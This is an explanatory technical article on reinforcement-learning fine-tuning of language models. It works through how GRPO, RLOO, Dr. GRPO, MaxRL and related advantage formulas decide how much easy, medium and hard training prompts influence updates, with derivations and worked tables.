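# How reward and advantage design decides which training prompts a language model learns from in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

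## How does reinforcement-learning fine-tuning turn rewards into updates?

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning comes late in the training of a large language model. The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train it on example answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. In both stages the model imitates existing text. In the reinforcement-learning stage, it writes its own answers to a set of problems, a scorer grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so.

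At first, the scorer was a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For mathematics and programming, it can be something simpler, a short program called a verifier that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against its tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) treats this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a separate branch. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the verifier simply gives an answer 1 if it contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise.

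A training set can include problems the model already solves nearly every time and others it never solves. How much each problem changes the model's parameters depends on the calculation that converts scores into updates.

### One training step

A prompt is one problem or request from the training set. A rollout is one complete answer that the model samples for it. Because the sampling is random, the same prompt produces different rollouts, and on many prompts some are right and some are wrong. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce the whole family of algorithms to a short recipe, which in slightly more detail runs like this:

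1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set, in the plain version with equal chances for all.
2. For each prompt, sample G rollouts from the current model. These form the prompt's group.
3. Run the verifier on every rollout to get its reward.
4. Convert the rewards of each group into advantages, one signed number per rollout.
5. Change the parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

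The loop then repeats with the slightly changed model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), which introduced the algorithm GRPO (defined below), trained on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampled 64 rollouts for each question in a batch, and made a single update before generating new rollouts.

The pass rate p of a prompt is the probability that the current model answers it correctly. Formally, one adds up the probabilities of all the answers that the verifier would accept:

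p(x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over the correct answers y

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model (the policy) produces y when given x. A prompt is hard if the model's current pass rate on it is low, so hardness depends on both the prompt and the model, and it changes during training.

If k of the G rollouts in a group are correct, k/G is only a rough estimate of the prompt's pass rate p, which can't be observed directly. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.25, a group of eight has exactly two correct rollouts only 31% of the time, and none about 10% of the time.

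### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the expected reward on a prompt is just its pass rate, so the plain objective is the average pass rate over the training set. To climb it, the algorithm needs the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the objective rises fastest. Written out directly, that gradient is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, which is far too many to list. An identity from calculus gets around this: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, ∇π = π · ∇ log π. Putting this in turns the impossible sum into an average over answers that the model actually samples:

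∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

J is the expected reward, R(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which changing the parameters most quickly makes answer y more probable. Training samples some answers and, for each one, moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the answer's reward. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

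Apart from the multiplier R, this is the same update that supervised training would make on the answer y. Davis and Recht stress that, with rewards of 0 and 1, plain reinforcement learning is supervised training on the model's own correct answers. A model that never answers a prompt correctly therefore has nothing to train on for that prompt, and they write that "no sophisticated implementation of policy gradient can circumvent this constraint."

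The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and the reward comes only when the answer is complete. The simplest method therefore multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability by the same number. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that this suits language models well, because a partial answer has no true reward.

### Why subtract a baseline?

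Suppose the verifier gave a reward of 11 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one. The task would be the same, but training would strongly push up the probability of every sampled rollout, right or wrong, and would favor the right ones only by a small difference between large numbers. Subtracting a reference value b, called the baseline, from the reward removes the common part, so the multiplier becomes R − b.

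This does not alter the expected update. For a fixed prompt, the contribution of the baseline is

E[ b · ∇ log π(y | x) ] = b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

The middle step uses the earlier identity, and the last step uses the fact that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The argument requires that b not depend on the rollout it multiplies.

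A toy model with one parameter shows how a baseline reduces noise. The model has two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a logistic function of the parameter gives the probability of the right one, currently 0.25. The slope of the log-probability is +0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a right rollout contributes 0.75 and a wrong one 0, which averages to 0.1875. With the pass rate as baseline, a right rollout contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance drops from about 0.105 to 0.047, so the same precision takes fewer than half as many rollouts.

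The mean reward is a sensible default baseline, but subtracting it doesn't always reduce variance. In the same toy model, it increases the variance when the pass rate is 0.9. Wang and colleagues describe the expected reward as the optimal baseline, but this is strictly true only when a rollout's reward is unrelated to the size of its gradient. The two are closely related in the toy model, and how closely they are related in a large network has to be measured.

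The difference R − b is the advantage. It is positive when a choice turns out better than what the policy typically achieves from the same starting point (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*). A correct answer therefore gets a small advantage on a prompt the model nearly always solves and a large one on a prompt it nearly always fails.

### RLOO and GRPO

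Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for this stage, trains a separate network, the critic, to predict the baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the language model itself, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. Shao and colleagues add that the critic is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. Two papers from February 2024 dropped the critic and took the baseline from the other rollouts for the same prompt.

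REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO, compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Ahmadian and colleagues took it over from earlier work by Kool and colleagues (2019). With rᵢ for the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards in the group) / (G − 1)

The baseline for a rollout never includes that rollout's own reward, so the condition above holds exactly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes the estimator as unbiased, and adds that it has lower variance and doesn't require keeping a critic in memory. Ahmadian and colleagues found that RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tried. They tested dialogue and summarization with learned reward models, so the result is good evidence that a critic is unnecessary in that setting, but only indirect evidence about mathematics with a verifier.

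Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath*. It subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step known as standardization:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

When k of G rollouts are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is the square root of (k/G)(1 − k/G). GRPO became widely known through DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model trained with it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that removes two of GRPO's divisions, one by the standard deviation and one by the length of each answer. The advantage in Dr. GRPO is the reward minus the group mean.

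Including the rollout's own reward in that mean only rescales the advantages, although it seems to violate the condition on baselines. The reward minus the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, so with eight rollouts per prompt, every advantage is seven eighths of its unbiased size. Because this factor is the same for every prompt, a slightly higher learning rate compensates for it, and a mean-only baseline gives the same balance between prompts as RLOO. Standardization changes that balance because it divides by the standard deviation, which varies from group to group.

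Practical implementations also use clipping and a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Once a token's probability has shifted beyond a set ratio in the direction its advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the model being updated is still the one that produced the rollouts, so clipping has no effect. Even in PPO runs, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has drifted from that of a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The main purpose of the penalty is to keep the model's outputs within the range that a learned reward model can score reliably. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*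 argues that this concern doesn't apply with a rule-based verifier, and sets the penalty to zero. Wang and colleagues report that two later training recipes, OLMo 3 and Magistral, do the same.

Most analyses of prompts' relative influence on training leave out both devices, as Davis and Recht do. This is a fair simplification for a run that samples new rollouts after every update. It is less safe for systems that reuse old rollouts or keep generating while the parameters change.

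### A group worked by hand

If a prompt has G = 8 rollouts and k = 2 of them are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is about 0.433. A correct rollout's reward is 0.75 above the mean and a wrong one's is 0.25 below it, and GRPO divides both differences by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus group mean | RLOO | GRPO |
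|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +0.86 | +1.73 |
| Each of the 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

(Code that computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G gets 0.463, and GRPO advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.) The advantages in every column add up to zero. Since there are three times as many wrong rollouts as correct ones, the advantage of each of the two correct rollouts is three times as large in magnitude as that of a wrong one.

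On a second prompt, four of the eight rollouts are correct, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Correct rollouts get an advantage of +0.5 and incorrect ones −0.5 without standardization; under GRPO they get +1 and −1. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 4.0 without standardization, compared with 3.0 for the first prompt. Under GRPO the totals are 8.0 and 6.9, so the first prompt's total rises from 75% to about 87% of the second's. A third prompt, which the model answers correctly all eight times, has a total of zero under either formula.

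The training loop draws all three prompts equally often and generates eight rollouts for each, but the prompts do not count equally. How much each one counts depends on the advantage formula, which engineers usually justify as a way to reduce noise. Davis and Recht show that the formula also determines which function of the pass rate the algorithm maximizes. The sum of the advantages only roughly measures a prompt's influence, because some pass rates are easier to move than others. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measures the gradients themselves in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight. Prompts with solve rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so learning on one could not affect the others, whereas in a real model it would.

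In machine learning, a curriculum is a deliberate ordering of the training examples, often from easy to hard. The loop described above has no such ordering, but its emphasis on different prompts still changes during training. The model may almost never solve a prompt at the start, solve it half the time some hundreds of steps later, and eventually solve it every time. The prompt's advantages grow and then vanish accordingly. This changing emphasis, which results from the rewards and the advantage formula, is called an implicit curriculum.

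## When does a prompt teach the model nothing?

Group-relative methods score a rollout only by comparing it with the other rollouts for the same prompt. If all of them get the same reward, the group mean equals that reward and every rollout's difference from the mean is zero. RLOO's baseline also equals that reward, so its advantages are zero too. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero in this case, so implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero. The prompt's G rollouts therefore add nothing to the policy gradient.

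With rewards of 0 and 1, a group is silent if all its rollouts are wrong or all are correct. The rollouts are independent samples, each correct with probability p. All G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, and since both can't happen at once, the probabilities add:

P(silent) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
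| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Pass rates of p and 1 − p give the same values in the table, so 0.95 matches 0.05. For very hard prompts, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one right and one wrong answer, is roughly G × p, where G is the group size. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of eight is mixed about 8% of the time. *Curate the Learning Signal for Reinforcement Learning* also uses this approximation.

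The formula treats a prompt the same way whether all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, but training loses much more when they are all wrong, because the model still has to learn how to solve the prompt. When they are all correct, the model has probably mastered the prompt already, and the loss is mostly computing time.

### Silent groups in a real dataset

How much this matters depends on how many prompts in a training set sit near the extremes. Big-Math is a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems, each published with the number of times the model Llama-3.1-8B solved it in 64 tries. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick put these solve rates into the formula and averaged over the whole collection:

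| Group size G | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent share | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They also drew groups of 4, 8 and 16 from the 64 recorded rollouts and found that 59%, 43% and 30% of prompts, respectively, contributed nothing to the update. At the common setting of eight rollouts, fewer than 300 of a batch of 512 such prompts would contribute. These figures describe one fixed model. The share changes during training, and in Bay and Yearick's simulation it rose toward 100% because more and more prompts had only correct rollouts.

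Bay and Yearick also claim that 11.2% of the problems are silent at every group size: the 4.0% that Llama never solved and the 7.2% that it always solved. But 64 rollouts per problem are too few to show this. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% would fail all 64 about half the time, and one with a pass rate of 4.6% would still do so one time in twenty. The 11.2% is a direct count of silent groups at G = 64. Larger groups would lower it by an unknown amount, so it is an upper limit on the share of problems that are silent at every group size.

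It also suggests that the 17% in the table is too high. The formula needs the true pass rate, but Bay and Yearick used the observed one. The formula then gives a problem with 0 successes in 64 tries a 100% chance of being silent in the next 64, and a problem with one success a chance of just over one in three. Because the formula is convex in the pass rate p, random error in the observed rates raises its average. The effect is negligible for groups of four and grows as G approaches the 64 tries behind each estimate.

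### A zero estimate of a non-zero gradient

A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 still has a gradient, although people often describe hard prompts as having "no gradient". In the one-parameter model used earlier to explain baselines, the slope of the pass rate is p(1 − p), here 0.0475, so there is a direction that improves the model. But training uses an estimate of this slope from eight rollouts, and that estimate is exactly zero about two times in three. *Curate the Learning Signal for Reinforcement Learning* calls the true quantity the gradient and the usable part of the estimate the learning signal.

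An average can hide how many groups give the model nothing to learn from. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates the expected sum of squared advantages for this same case, without standardization, as 7 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.3325. But about 66% of groups have a sum of zero, and the mixed groups average almost 1. Under GRPO the contrast is sharper because standardization gives every mixed group the same sum of squared advantages, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) proves. A prompt's expected sum is therefore proportional to its chance of producing a mixed group.

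Extra weight can't produce a learning signal from a group whose rollouts all get the same reward, because their advantages are zero and any finite weight, as *Curate the Learning Signal* puts it, "multiplies zero". If a developer multiplies the advantages of all hard prompts by ten, the rare groups with mixed rewards contribute ten times as much to the gradient, while the groups with identical rewards still contribute nothing. Each hard prompt then counts for more on average, but its influence is concentrated in a few large updates. To get fewer zeros, the developer has to change what the group contains or how the verifier scores it, for instance with extra rollouts, hints, replacement of groups with identical rewards (dynamic sampling), or graded rewards that break ties.

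The true gradient also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) shows that under GRPO the gradient's size is at most a constant times √(p(1 − p)), provided that the gradient of each token's log-probability is bounded. The paper treats this and the high rate of silent groups as two independent reasons why very hard and very easy prompts waste computation. The two partly overlap with a mean-only baseline (RLOO or Dr. GRPO), since the average update is small because so many groups contribute zero, but with standardization, small groups do cause a further loss.

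### How large does a group need to be?

Bay and Yearick calculate this loss. In their one-parameter model, the GRPO update from a group with k correct rollouts is √(k(G − k))/G, which is also the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As groups grow, the average update approaches √(p(1 − p)). In small groups it falls short, by a fraction of roughly 1/(8Gp(1 − p)). If one is willing to lose a fraction ε of the large-group update, the group size has to be about

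G ≈ 1 / (8 ε p(1 − p))

A prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 needs exactly 11 rollouts to keep 95% of its large-group update, and one with a pass rate of 0.05 needs 69. The approximation gives 10 and 53, so it underestimates how many rollouts hard prompts need. With the usual eight rollouts, the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gets only 54% of its large-group update.

The shortfall arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. At a pass rate of 0.05, the true standard deviation is 0.22. In a group of eight, the measured value is zero if all the rewards are the same. If they differ, it is at least 0.33, so GRPO divides by too large a number.

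The group-size law therefore depends on standardization and doesn't apply to every method. With a mean-only baseline, the average update in the same model is p(1 − p) × (G − 1)/G, so every prompt loses the same fraction of its update, 1/G. Larger groups still reduce noise and make it less common for a prompt to produce no update, but they don't change the average balance between easy and hard prompts.

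More rollouts per prompt also have a drawback even if the total number of rollouts stays the same. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out that going from 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt at a pass rate of 0.5 cuts the typical error of the baseline only from 0.19 to 0.13, and halves the number of different prompts in the batch.

### Is the group baseline biased against hard prompts?

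Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that group-relative methods systematically shortchange hard prompts. Their argument begins with the fact that silent groups don't update the model, so they look only at the mixed ones. Those groups are a skewed sample. At a pass rate of 0.05 with eight rollouts, a mixed group has at least one correct answer, so its mean reward is at least 0.125. The average over all mixed groups is

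(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G) ≈ 0.15

This is about three times the true pass rate. A baseline that is too high makes every advantage too low, and Yang and colleagues conclude that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit. For easy prompts the baseline is too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

The arithmetic is right, but whether it amounts to a bias in training depends on what one averages over. Here are the mean advantages for the same case, without standardization:

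| | Correct rollout | Wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus true pass rate | +0.95 | −0.05 |
| Reward minus group mean, mixed groups only | +0.83 | −0.145 |
| Reward minus group mean, all groups | +0.83 | −0.044 |

On a hard prompt, correct rollouts get an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, because a mean-only advantage is seven eighths of the RLOO advantage. Averaging over only mixed groups barely changes this, because a correct answer to a hard prompt almost never lands in a silent group, where all rollouts get the same reward. Wrong rollouts get about three times the proper penalty of 0.05 in mixed groups and none in silent groups, so their average penalty over all groups is seven eighths of 0.05.

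The mean-centered estimator is therefore unbiased up to a constant, as long as the average includes the zeros from silent groups. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the expected error is zero without the restriction to mixed groups. Discarding silent groups and refilling the batch with randomly drawn prompts doesn't bring the bias back, because it scales up every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor. The complaint still partly holds for GRPO proper, where dividing by an inflated standard deviation makes the update on hard prompts smaller than it would be with a large group.

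Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, keeps a running estimate of the model's accuracy. If a prompt's group scores below that estimate, the method enlarges the advantages of its correct answers and shrinks the penalties on its wrong ones. It does the reverse for easy prompts. Added to GRPO on the model Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. The average also rose in the other eight combinations of model and algorithm they tried. This is decent evidence that the reweighting helps in their setting. It is little evidence about the bias, because favoring correct answers to hard prompts could help for other reasons, and because silent groups still provide no training signal under this method.

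### Can a unanimous group still produce an update?

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Any other baseline gives non-zero advantages even when all the answers agree. A value network, the critic that GRPO dropped, predicts the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far. If it predicts 0.05 at the start of an answer and all eight rollouts are wrong, the first token of each gets an advantage of −0.05. If it predicts 0.95 and all eight are right, each first token gets +0.05. Bay and Yearick mention a simpler baseline, a fixed constant. With a constant of 0.5, every wrong answer gets −0.5 and every right one gets +0.5, regardless of the other rewards in the group.

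A value network can work without groups. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning puzzles with a single rollout per prompt, where subtracting the group mean would have made every advantage zero. An imperfect value network doesn't bias the expected update, but it can make individual updates noisier. On Sudoku, an ordinary value network did worse than the group mean, while one that was given the solved grid did better than both. The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from unanimous groups, because a value network also assigns different advantages to different tokens.

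In *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis penalize groups in which every answer is wrong. The Linear-R rule divides the reward minus the group mean by the group mean, and gives each answer in an all-wrong group an advantage of −1. The Plateau-R rule gives −1/2. Starting from a base model that solved 2.5% of a set of arithmetic puzzles, training with either rule raised accuracy to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO and RLOO. On models that had already been through supervised training on reasoning, the choice of rule made no meaningful difference.

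What could a model learn from eight wrong answers? Pushing their probability down has to push the probability of something else up. Averaged over all the wrong answers the model might give, the push is

−Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = −∇(1 − p) = ∇p, summed over the wrong answers y

This direction raises the pass rate, so an all-wrong group does contain information, but the information is poor. A group only rules out the answers it contains, and on a problem with thousands of possible mistakes, most of the probability those answers lose will go to other mistakes.

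The information from unanimous groups doesn't add to what mixed groups provide. A baseline that doesn't depend on the rollout leaves the expected update unchanged, so whatever it adds in unanimous groups, it takes away in mixed ones. At a pass rate of 0.05 with eight rollouts, all-wrong groups supply about 3.5% of the expected update if the baseline is 0.05 and about 35% if it is 0.5, but the total is the same. Under Linear-R, the same calculation shows that all-wrong groups supply at most 1/G of a prompt's expected update, where G is the number of rollouts. That is at most about 6% for the arithmetic puzzles, where Heckel and colleagues used 16 rollouts. Their gain there probably comes more from the extra weight on hard prompts with a few correct answers than from the penalty on prompts with none.

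None of these methods can reinforce behavior that the model never samples. As the pass rate approaches zero, ∇p does too, and the penalties on wrong answers become noise that averages to zero. With a pass rate of one in a million and eight rollouts per visit, a prompt would need about 125,000 visits, on average, to produce its first correct answer. Venkatraman and colleagues had this kind of problem on a benchmark of formal mathematical proofs, where their usual model "failed to obtain any training signal", and they had to switch to a different one.

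The model can also start to solve a prompt that has not yet contributed to an update. All prompts share the model's parameters, so what the model learns on easier problems can raise its pass rate on that prompt until a group contains a correct answer.

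## How does the advantage formula weight easy, medium and hard prompts?

A prompt's average influence depends on how often its groups contain both right and wrong answers and on how large the advantages are in those groups. Davis and Recht combine the two in a single increasing function of the pass rate, h(p), which depends on the advantage formula. They prove that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the common formulas all make training perform gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over the training prompts.

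The prompt weight, w(p) = h′(p), is the slope of h. It measures how much the objective rises when a prompt's pass rate rises slightly. If w is 4 for a hard prompt and 2 for a medium one, raising the hard prompt's pass rate by one percentage point adds as much to the objective as raising the medium prompt's by two.

### From advantages to an objective

In all the formulas discussed here, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether the rollout is correct and on s, the number of correct answers among the other G − 1 rollouts in its group of G. The advantage is b_s if the rollout is correct and a_s if it is wrong.

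Hold s fixed for now. The other rollouts are independent of this one, so its expected contribution is a sum over every answer the model might give. Each answer contributes its probability times its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. The identity π · ∇ log π = ∇π simplifies this to

b_s · Σ ∇π (over correct answers) + a_s · Σ ∇π (over wrong answers) = b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p

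because the probabilities of the correct answers add up to p and those of the wrong answers to 1 − p. Now let s vary. It follows a binomial distribution with G − 1 trials and success probability p, so the expected update is w(p) ∇p, where

w(p) = Σ (b_s − a_s) · C(G − 1, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s), summed from s = 0 to G − 1

and C(G − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s rollouts out of G − 1. By the chain rule, w(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p) for any function h with slope w, which completes the proof. In words, a prompt's weight is the average gap between the advantage a rollout would get if it were correct and the one it would get if it were wrong, with the rest of the group unchanged.

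In plain REINFORCE, a correct rollout gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the gap is always 1. RLOO subtracts the same baseline from both, so the gap stays at 1. In Dr. GRPO, the gap is (G − 1)/G for every s. With all three, h is p up to a constant factor, and every prompt has the same weight.

In GRPO, the gap between the advantage a rollout gets if it is correct and if it is wrong depends on how many of the other rollouts in its group are correct. In a group of eight, if the other seven are all wrong, a correct rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one gets 0, because all eight rewards would then be equal. The gap is 1.77 if three or four of the others are correct, and 2.65 again if all seven are. Averaging over the number of correct rollouts among the other seven gives a weight of 2.47 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 1.86 at 0.5, so each point of improvement counts for a third more on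 the hard prompt than on the medium one.

As groups grow, the measured standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)) and the weight approaches 1/√(p(1 − p)). The hard prompt then has 2.3 times the weight of the medium one. This limiting weight is the slope of the function h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that statisticians know h as a variance-stabilizing transformation. The noise in an observed success rate depends on the true rate, and applying h to the observed rate makes the noise nearly the same for all true rates.

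The theorem assumes fresh rollouts from the current model, binary rewards and no clipping. It doesn't cover GRPO's division by answer length, since the advantage would then depend on more than correctness. It does cover the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves GRPO's h back towards p.

### What each formula maximizes

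Rejection sampling discards wrong answers and averages the gradients of the correct ones. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces a similar method, MaxRL, which divides the reward minus the group mean by the group mean. Both methods approach h = log p as groups grow. Dividing the same difference by the variance of the rewards, instead of their standard deviation, makes h close to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

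Other methods aim to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. That chance is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case in which one more correct answer changes the outcome. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, describe a pass@8 method that credits a correct rollout only if it is the sole success among eight. In Davis and Recht's formula, the gap is then 1 for s = 0 and 0 otherwise, so the weight is proportional to (1 − p)⁷, as is the slope of pass@8.

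| Advantage formula | h(p) | w(p) |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO, Dr. GRPO | p | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) |
| Rejection sampling and MaxRL, large groups | log p | 1/p |
| Division by the variance, large groups | log(p/(1 − p)) | 1/(p(1 − p)) |
| Pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)^k | k(1 − p)^(k−1) |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since the learning rate can offset any common factor. The weight at a pass rate of 0.05 is 10 times the weight at 0.5 under log p and 89 times under pass@8. The pass@8 objective gives the medium prompt almost no weight because at least one of eight attempts at it already succeeds 99.6% of the time.

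With a single training prompt, it doesn't matter which h a run maximizes, since raising p raises every h. A model that can solve every prompt also reaches the maximum of every h. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer any h to p itself, and compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions in classification. But they allow that h may affect the path of the optimization. Real runs stop well before every prompt is solved, and the prompts share one set of parameters, so the final model depends mostly on that path.

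### Why more rollouts change MaxRL's objective

The logarithm has a series expansion in powers of 1 − p:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that k rollouts all fail, or 1 minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues accordingly describe it as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood, the usual objective of supervised learning. If one keeps the first T terms, the weight is a geometric series:

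w(p) = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(T−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

With T = 1 this is 1, and as T grows it approaches 1/p.

The number of rollouts, G, sets T. Suppose the update for a prompt is the average gradient of its correct rollouts, or zero if there are none. In the notation above, b_s = G/(s + 1) and a_s = 0. The binomial sum then equals (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p, the probability that the group contains a correct answer divided by the pass rate, so T = G. Davis and Recht had found the same function for rejection sampling, written as log p plus a remainder that shrinks as groups grow. The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts a baseline and skips groups with no correct answer, which lowers T to G − 1.

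| Rollouts per prompt | MaxRL weight at p = 0.05 | MaxRL weight at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 19.2 | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| Limit | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Under RLOO the same ratio is 1 for any group size, and extra rollouts only make the estimate less noisy. Under MaxRL, going from 8 to 64 rollouts more than triples the relative weight of the hard prompt, so raising the group size to reduce gradient noise also changes the objective being maximized. GRPO's objective also changes with group size, but its ratio only rises from 1.3 with eight rollouts to 2.3 as the group size goes to infinity, and it approaches the arcsine objective instead of the logarithm.

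Tajwar and colleagues tested the derivation on image classification, where one can compute the probability of the right label and train the model directly on its logarithm. With enough rollouts, MaxRL closely matched this exact training, while REINFORCE failed to improve when starting accuracy was low.

Davis and Recht describe a way to maximize log p exactly, without a truncated series. Their procedure samples answers to a prompt until it has a fixed number of correct ones, then averages their gradients. A prompt with pass rate p needs 1/p rollouts on average for each correct answer, which is 20 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 1,000 at 0.001.

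The two papers disagree about whether log p is a better-justified objective than the alternatives. Tajwar and colleagues call it the principled objective because supervised learning maximizes the log-probability of the right label. Davis and Recht respond that the parallel holds only when a prompt has a single correct answer. It holds well enough for most mathematics problems, if one treats the final result as the label and the reasoning before it as a hidden intermediate step. The parallel is looser for programming tasks, where many different programs pass the tests and log p is the log-probability of passing.

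### The update from a single group

The weights above describe averages over many groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives an exact formula for a single group, called the group-standard-deviation identity. Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct, with 0 < k < G. Let S₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the correct rollouts, S₋ the average over the wrong ones, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, so σ² = k(G − k)/G².

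Under GRPO, each of the k correct rollouts has an advantage of (G − k)/(Gσ), and each of the G − k wrong ones has −k/(Gσ). The update is the average over the group of advantage times gradient:

(1/G) · [k · (G − k)/(Gσ) · S₊ − (G − k) · k/(Gσ) · S₋] = k(G − k)/(G²σ) · (S₊ − S₋) = σ (S₊ − S₋)

GRPO's update for a group is the contrast between correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. Thrampoulidis and colleagues use the same expression to compare GRPO with other methods. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation, so its multiplier is σ². MaxRL's multiplier is 1 − k/G, the fraction of wrong answers. Dividing by the variance instead gives a multiplier of 1 for every group that has both correct and incorrect answers. For a given group, all four methods therefore update the model in the same direction and differ only in the size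 of the update.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL | Division by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 1 |

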